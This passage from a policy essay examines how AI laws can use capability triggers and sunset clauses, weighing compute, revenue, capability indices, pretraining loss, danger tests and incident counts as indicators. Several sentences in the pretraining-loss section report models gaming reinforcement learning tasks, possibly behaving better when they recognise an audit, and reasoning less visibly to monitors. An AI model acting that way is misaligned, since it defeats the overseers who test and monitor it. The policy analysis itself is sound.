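# Capability triggers and sunset clauses in AI law: designing for uncertain progress

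## Two ways to make an AI law conditional, and the errors they guard against

Capability triggers and sunset clauses both make a law's force depend on what happens after it passes. Under a trigger, duties start or stop when a stated quantity (the indicator) crosses a stated level (the threshold). Under a sunset clause, all or part of a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers have put both into AI statutes and bills, largely because AI keeps changing. Nobody knows whether AI systems will keep improving at the present pace, stop improving for good, or pause and then resume.

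The trigger in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the amount of computation used to train a model. The law applies to "frontier models", which *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report by the time of release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer that also has revenue above $500 million a year must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. None of these requirements apply to a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

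Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act has a plain sunset clause. It took effect in May 2024 with a repeal date one year later, and it required businesses in licensed professions, such as accounting and nursing, to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) made a single change, moving the repeal date from May 1, 2025 to July 1, 2027. Legislators also used the occasion to reconsider the disclosure duty. In the same session, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, they limited it to cases where someone asks or where the interaction is high-risk. A later bill, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), renumbers parts of the act but keeps the 2027 date.

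Most laws have neither a capability trigger nor a sunset clause, and the permanent rule is the baseline for judging both. For example, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte of California circulated in 2026, would raise federal penalties for fraud committed using AI. The outline from his office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, lists no threshold or end date for that provision. It would apply to weak and strong models alike until Congress changed it.

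### The two errors

A law written for uncertain progress can fail in two ways. It can remove safeguards during a slowdown that turns out to be temporary (premature dismantling), or it can keep costly duties in force when the risk they address does not arrive (unneeded burden).

Lawyers already worry about a static version of these two errors. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) advised a California working group that legislators should assume by default that any threshold will go stale. A stale threshold may cover large systems that turn out to pose few or manageable risks, miss small models that better methods have made dangerous, or do both. These errors concern which models a law covers at a given moment. A drafter who gets that right can still make the errors of premature dismantling and unneeded burden, which concern when the law is in force.

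A legislature could easily avoid dismantling protections too early by passing a broad permanent law, or avoid unneeded burdens by passing no law. Avoiding both errors is harder because one is much more visible than the other. Companies pay for unneeded duties every year, can put a figure on them and can complain about them. The harm from premature dismantling is invisible until progress resumes, and by then the legislature has to rebuild. Rebuilding is slow. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2024, the state needed a full year to enact SB 53, which is much lighter.

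That asymmetry favours keeping safeguards through a slowdown, but only up to a point. If being caught without them would do nine times as much harm as carrying them needlessly, keeping them is better whenever the chance that progress resumes exceeds one in ten. Someone who thinks the ratio is nearer to one, or that the duties do little good, would need a higher chance to justify keeping them. Unneeded duties are also harder to remove than they seem. Obernolte's draft, for instance, would make large developers hire licensed auditors, who would then have a strong reason to defend the requirement because their business would depend on it.

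### What happens when the legislature does nothing

The designs differ most sharply when nobody votes.

| Design | Result if the legislature does nothing | Who must find a majority to change that result |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | The duties stay | People who want the duties gone |
| Sunset clause | The duties end on the set date | People who want the duties kept |
| Trigger | The duties start or stop with the indicator | People who want a different indicator or threshold |

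A rule lapses when it expires because no renewal passed in time, whether or not anyone meant to end it. This can happen because legislatures often fail to act without having decided anything. In June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* noted that the federal legal authorities that let companies share information about cyber threats, with protection from liability, would expire at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress acted. The expiry date did not depend on whether the threats had eased.

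A sunset clause therefore makes renewal depend on the political mood when the law expires, and political attention to AI has not tracked AI progress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how that attention has shifted. In 2023 safety was a leading concern for policymakers. By February 2025 the international AI safety summits had become an "AI Action Summit", and the British and American safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release but settled for a voluntary scheme. If Congress had passed a safety law in late 2023 with an eighteen-month sunset, renewal would have come up in the spring of 2025, when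 political interest in safety was low even though models were improving faster than when the law passed.

A trigger doesn't entirely remove the need for that vote, because the threshold is itself a permanent rule. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but its report goes to the legislature, and the number in the statute stays the same until legislators change it. So a trigger protects against inattention only while its indicator tracks the risk. If the indicator stops tracking the risk, the law can result in either error without anyone noticing, since there is no date on which someone has to review it.

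Whether a sunset clause leads to more or less regulation depends on what the expiring provision does. Section 121 of Obernolte's draft would preempt, or override, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, probably including SB 53. It would expire three years after enactment, and if Congress then did nothing, the states could enforce their own rules again. According to the Cato Institute, the draft also puts a three-year sunset on all its provisions for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would evaluate models. Their expiry would mean less federal regulation.

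### Training compute, and what the count leaves out

The indicator in SB 53 is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days. CSIS defines FLOPs, the usual abbreviation, as operations per second, which is a measure of speed. A drafter who copied that definition would regulate the hardware instead of the training run.

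The components of the total depend on how developers build models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of examples. The standard metric for this stage is pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text; lower is better. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on tasks. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. A finished model also uses compute, known as inference compute, each time someone runs it. "Reasoning" models use a lot of it because they work through a problem at length before they answer.

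California's count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives uses the same formula. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone. Inference compute does not count, so a developer can run its model ten times longer on every question without adding to the statutory total.

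The distinction matters because pretraining no longer explains the differences between models very well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

Even a threshold that counts all training compute can miss capable models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53's duties do not start for those models, however capable they are, because the threshold stays fixed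 while better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields.

### Plateau, slowdown or shift

People who say that AI progress is stalling may mean any of three things, and the law ought to respond differently to each. In a lasting plateau, capability stops rising, so heavy duties aimed at future models become an unnecessary burden, but duties aimed at the dangers of existing models do not. In a temporary slowdown, capability stalls and later resumes rising, and the danger is that lawmakers will dismantle rules prematurely during the stall. In a shift, one source of progress weakens while others take over. Capability may not slow at all, but anyone who watches only the weakening source will think it has.

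The three can look alike while they are happening. Over the past few years, people have mostly mistaken shifts for plateaus.

Talk of a wall in pretraining spread in late 2024 and continued into the second half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was considerably more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how the drop in compute seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into a single score, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored about 126, GPT-4.5 scored about 137, and GPT-5 scored 150 less than six months after GPT-4.5.

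The broader trend was similar. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines described the data best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as steeply as the line for ordinary models.

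Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, had not sped up, although only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. For a law about biological weapons, for example, faster progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how fast the danger is growing.

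OpenAI's pretraining results, published in November 2026, show continued improvement through 2024 and 2025. They cover 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these results. The loss fell steadily by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The data come from one company and one kind of text, and loss alone doesn't show whether the gains came from bigger training runs or better methods. Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped improving. A legislature that had let its safeguards expire in 2025 because of that claim would have been without them when the acceleration began.

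Progress at the end of 2026 is fast, and people who predicted that it would stall have been wrong so far, but a slowdown could still come. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure progress by the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete. Both that length and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. They doubt that compute can keep growing at the same rate through 2030, and in their model slower growth in compute means slower growth in what agents can do. The model assumes that AI cannot improve itself through software alone, so it may be too pessimistic about progress after compute growth slows. Other limits would be temporary. Even the richest companies need years to build data centres, as Transformer points out, but progress delayed by construction would resume once the data centres were built.

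A slowdown could also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats slowing frontier development as a live proposal, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross them only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a pause is meant to be temporary, but it would flatten the indicators a legislature might use to decide whether its safeguards are still worth the burden. If a sunset date fell during the pause, the rules would expire just before they were needed. Drafters can choose how the law behaves during a slowdown even though they can't know when the next one will come or what will cause it.

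## Choosing the indicator that activates duties

Drafters can choose from at least seven indicators for a trigger. Those that give the earliest warning tend to be the least closely connected to danger. For example, a developer sets its computing budget months before a model exists, when nobody can know what the model will be able to do. Incident reports describe actual harm, but only after it has happened.

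| Indicator | What it measures | Who can measure it | How early it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train one model | The developer, or an auditor with its records | Before training starts | Better methods, and compute spent outside the training run |
| Revenue or spending | Size of the company | Accountants and tax authorities | Spending: before training. Revenue: after release | Capable models from small companies |
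| General capability index | Overall skill across many tests | Anyone with access to the model | After training | Dangerous skills outside the tests |
| Pretraining loss | How well the raw model predicts text | The developer | Midway through training | Everything that reinforcement learning adds |
| Dangerous-capability tests | How much a model helps with a specific harm | Specialists with access to the model | Late in training or afterwards | Dangers nobody thought to test |
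| AI's share of AI research | How much AI speeds up a developer's own research | The developer, or evaluators working inside it | Before the next models exist | Misuse of current models |
| Reported incidents | Harm and near misses | Companies, users and victims | After the event | Disasters with no precedent |

### What goes into the compute total

Training compute became the default indicator because a developer allocates it before training begins, an auditor can check it afterwards, and the unit is the same at every company. It also used to track capability well. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute and more of it reliably produced a stronger model, according to an Epoch AI article written with Google DeepMind staff. Even then, compute was an imperfect proxy for risk, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), because some models that use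 a lot of compute may be harmless and some small ones may be harmful.

Training compute has become harder to add up. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a statute would have to answer. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, so does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does every use of it count as training? If one model discovers a more efficient design for the next, does the first model's compute count toward the second's total? Two states could answer differently, and the same model would then be covered by one state's law but not the other's.

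Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is especially awkward for compute thresholds. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would need only 3 × 10^24. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total, as the European Commission does. It would also count repeated computation and abandoned branches of a training run, since developers could otherwise leave out much of the compute they used.

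### How a fixed compute line drifts

Even if a legislature settles all of that, a fixed compute threshold weakens every year because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes takes 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations t years later.

| Years after the law passes | Compute needed for the same capability | What a 10^26 model is worth in the original year's compute |
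|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

After three years, a developer could stay just under the compute threshold and still match a model that would originally have needed more than 200 times that much compute. The sixfold estimate may well be wrong, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed would still fall 27-fold in three years.

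Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations is consistent with this arithmetic. Many took far less, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. That would cover many more models at first, but efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cancel out the tenfold cut in about 15 months.

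A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing budgets grow, ordinary models cross it along with dangerous ones. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and two had taken more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). These forecasts count models worldwide, including some that the EU could not regulate.

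To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and running models. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used 90% of the training compute.

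That last step assumes that developers keep increasing the compute used in single training runs, but Anthropic mostly hasn't, and OpenAI didn't with GPT-5. The forecast for 10^26 therefore now looks high. The forecast for the EU threshold is less affected, because a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations still counts towards it. The starting counts are also uncertain because they rest on outsiders' estimates, which have usually been too high for Anthropic.

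Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. With this threshold, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 newly covered models a year. A regulator could plan around that number, but the law could stop covering a company because a rival had trained a larger model, even though the company's own model was as dangerous as before.

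### Why a pretraining slowdown can look like safety

If pretraining runs stop growing, few new models will cross a compute threshold, but risk may still be rising. Epoch AI identifies three reasons why compute totals and capability diverge: some training compute adds far more capability than the rest, some is left out of the total, and some capability comes from how people deploy the model.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, illustrates the uneven returns to compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o, using less than a tenth as much compute for the reasoning training as for the original pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest tier of a competition mathematics test, although o1 also benefited from thinking longer during the tests. Spending the same extra compute on more pretraining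 would have barely changed the results. If a developer had a base model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, a similar upgrade would bring the total to at most 8.8 × 10^25, still under California's threshold.

Much of the compute outside the total goes into preparing for training. Developers use models to write training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI did not. Developers also train "reward models" to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and regulatory totals exclude the compute used to train them.

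Deployment matters most for a law that has to judge models already on the market. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents cybersecurity tasks and varied the limit on how many tokens (short chunks of text) they could process. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. The compute total counted under a statute would be the same at both limits. The larger budget also made the past year's trend look about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of it. On a health benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, including hacking.

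There is decent evidence that compute thresholds still have some value. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that gains from longer thinking diminish and eventually stop, and that models with more training compute do better at any given token budget. To match a 10^25 model's score on GPQA Diamond, a 10^24 model needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts imply about 1.2.) So longer thinking can't raise a small model to every level of ability. However, the same analysis estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 73-fold a year, and cheap output from today's models can become training data for better ones.

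Lowering the compute threshold on a schedule would account for steady efficiency gains in pretraining, but not for a change in where capability comes from. Compute remains a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but low or flat compute is poor evidence that a model doesn't deserve one.

### Company revenue and spending

If the compute used in a single training run has become a weaker indicator, a developer's total compute may be a better one. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company can keep every training run below 10^26 operations and still spend heavily on compute.

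Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies on roughly this basis. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the models do and is easier for legislators to follow. They compare AI developers to banks. Financial law often attaches to the firm because a bank can become unsafe overnight through a failure in its own processes, whereas regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

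A company-based law can also cover risks unrelated to model size, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee. And it avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define which changes count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on whatever it is training or running.

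Critics worry about dangerous models from companies too small to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, their approach might not be adequate. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own, and they admit to having no very good answer for everyone else. The reply is correct as far as it goes. It supports having a company trigger, but not having only a company trigger. (Companies might also split themselves up to stay under the limit, a problem that the law already handles in banking and bankruptcy.)

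Revenue is a worse indicator than research spending, although SB 53 uses revenue to trigger its heaviest duties. A lab with no product has no revenue, however capable its models. A fixed revenue threshold also becomes stricter over time, the opposite of a compute threshold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. A developer with sales of $50 million would reach California's $500 million threshold in about two years at the 2024 rate and 13 months at the 2026 rate.

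In a lasting plateau, sales could keep climbing for years as customers adopted existing models. A sales threshold would then impose unneeded heavy duties on one company after another, without any new danger. Research spending would probably fall in a lasting plateau, but it could fall just as fast in a temporary slowdown if investors lost patience. A company might then drop below a spending threshold shortly before progress resumed.

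### General capability indices

A capability index measures the model itself. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in school examinations. In its simplest form, each model has an ability C and each test has a difficulty D. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, and is 50% when C equals D. Fitting all the results at once puts every model and test on a single scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this allows a model to be scored when it has taken only some of the tests, and harder tests to be added when the old ones become too easy.

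Anyone with access to a model can run the tests, but outsiders usually get access only at release. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes some internal tests. On that scale, its best released model in November 2026, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while the best model it was using internally scored 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which it released earlier in the year. A trigger tied to released models would therefore activate duties late, and the delay matters most for risks that arise inside the company.

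A statute that names a score also has to name the version of the index. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes how Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind its index to give better estimates of uncertainty. Any such revision could start or stop the duties of a company within half a point of a legal threshold. The statute also has to specify the testing conditions. Anthropic's comparison used Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the publicly available one, and AISI's results show how much a token limit alone can change a score.

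A more flexible option is for the statute to define the concept and a regulator to set the tests. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, without a fixed figure. The think tank wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. That would help with the index's other weakness, which is that it measures general skill rather than danger.

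### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has suggested an indicator that is available earlier in training. To calculate pretraining loss, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests taking the sentence "I really like chocolate", giving the model the first three words and noting the probability it assigns to the fourth. Repeat this for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

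loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means a probability of 50%. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this kind of prediction underlies the broader advance of AI, and that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss on OpenAI's scale falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, before crossing an agreed limit, developers would have to reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a long passage from the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for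 training, but*.

OpenAI is already close to the range. Its best internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for this year, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

Loss has several advantages as a trigger. It is a single number, it doesn't max out as ordinary tests do, and it might reveal new abilities before anyone has designed a test for them. A developer also knows it before starting the reinforcement learning that may make a model dangerous. Kaplan grants that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

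The main one is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. These are the figures Kaplan uses, as 机器之心 reports them, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
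| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models are indistinguishable by loss, yet the last scores more than ten points above the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A trigger tied to loss would not have activated during the rise of reasoning models.

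The losses in the table also aren't comparable across companies. Claude's figures look far better than OpenAI's, but each company measured its own models on its own text, and they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 12 averages 1.2 if a model splits it into 10 tokens, and 0.8 if a model splits it into 15. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this part of the problem, and several OpenAI employees said this adjustment is easy. A law would also need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

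Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing the final stage of pretraining. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, whereas lowering a model's score on a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed one can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. As evidence, Kaplan cites four models that went through reinforcement learning together. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, with the other two in between.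 This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited. However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but judges unrestrained reinforcement learning to be the greater danger.

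These objections are to a hard ceiling, and not all of them apply to a statutory trigger. If crossing a threshold only meant more testing and reporting, a developer would have much less reason to distort its training to avoid crossing it. Loss still doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so it can't be the only indicator. Used with others, though, it would show a revival in pretraining, like the one in 2026, before the resulting models were finished. Kaplan would also keep it as an early warning, alongside measures of finished models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring and their contribution to AI research.

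### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure a danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices attempt key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The test measures how much the model's help increases their success rate. Several developers already name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

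Measuring how much a model helps novices comes closest, of all the candidates, to what legislators care about, but it is slow and easy to get wrong. Suppose 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. Success has doubled, but a gap that size would occur by chance fairly often, so a statute that specified only a doubling could impose duties because of a chance result. The rule also has to specify the number of participants and how much effort testers put into getting the best out of the model. For example, AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have found no model able to complete the attack.

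Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem, which is that companies have a reason not to look for bad results if finding one activates costly duties. Much of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from developers' own research, so discouraging it would be a serious loss. They also doubt that anyone can yet write a legal definition of properties such as a tendency to deceive, because researchers disagree about how to measure them.

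To partly solve the incentive problem, the law must base the duty to test on something other than the test result, such as spending or training compute. The result can then determine which further duties apply. A company could still test half-heartedly, but it couldn't skip the test. This approach also works better than a compute threshold alone if pretraining slows down, provided the law requires new tests when a model gets better tools or a larger token budget.

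### AI's share of AI research

The most forward-looking indicator is how much AI contributes to its own improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal-style legislation that combines risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. A speed limit on it needs a legal capability threshold to determine when AI's role in research is large enough for the limit to apply, since training compute doesn't measure that role.

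The best attempt at such a measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights their confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A compute trigger would therefore miss the cause of the acceleration as well as many of the resulting models.

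A developer's rate of improvement would be difficult to turn into a legal threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If a statute set the threshold at a doubling, Anthropic and the regulator could both cite METR's estimates to support opposite conclusions. Few outsiders could settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that disclosure could help competitors.

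An evaluator and a developer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the developer wrote the threshold. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

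Easier measurements are available but weak. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and previous research had shown that people judge such things badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

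For now, this indicator suits a duty to give evaluators access and publish what they find. A speed limit that took effect at a precise figure would need better measurements than METR could get, even with eleven weeks of unusual access.

### Reported incidents

Using incidents as the indicator requires no theory of how capability leads to harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this is valuable because regulators may otherwise not know that a model is dangerous, but warns that the whole duty depends on how the law defines a serious incident.

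An incident count can trigger duties only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. That may be tolerable for fraud but not for a pandemic, where the first reported incident could be the catastrophe. Counts also depend on how many people use AI and how diligently companies report. If use triples while the rate of incidents per use halves, the total rises by 50% even though each use has become safer. A rule based on incidents per million uses would account for growth in use, but it would require collecting data on use.

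Incident counts can reveal growing harm even when AI stops progressing. During a plateau, criminals would still find new uses for existing models, while compute, loss and capability scores would all stay flat. Of these indicators, only rising incident counts would show that safeguards for existing models were still needed. But if only companies above a compute threshold have to report incidents, as under SB 53, the regulator learns nothing about harm from models below it. The reporting duty therefore needs to cover many more companies than the heavier duties it might activate.

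### Requiring one indicator or several

Since every candidate indicator has a large gap, most drafters will want more than one, and whether the law joins them with "and" or "or" greatly affects which developers it covers. Suppose two indicators each identify 80% of dangerous developers and wrongly include 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both indicators covers 64% of the dangerous developers and 1% of the harmless ones, while requiring only one covers 96% of the dangerous developers and 19% of the harmless ones. In practice the mistakes overlap, which narrows the difference.

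Requiring either indicator is better for light duties such as reporting and testing, which place little burden on a harmless company that gets included. It also protects against a shift in the source of progress, because one indicator can rise while the other stays flat. For expensive duties, the case for requiring both indicators is stronger, provided that one of them directly tests for danger.

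SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is. A company that keeps every model below the compute threshold avoids those duties, however much it earns and whatever its models can do. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the duties would cover high-revenue companies of this kind, but they would also cover every large retailer or bank that trains a small model for its own use, unless the bill counted only revenue from general-purpose AI.

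## Setting the threshold, updating it and switching duties off

After choosing an indicator, a drafter has to set a threshold. For training compute, legislators have mostly chosen 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. The larger difference is whether exceptions are possible. In the European Union, a company can contest the classification of its model if it exceeds the threshold, and the regulator can include a model that falls below it, but California allows neither.

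### How current laws and bills draw the line

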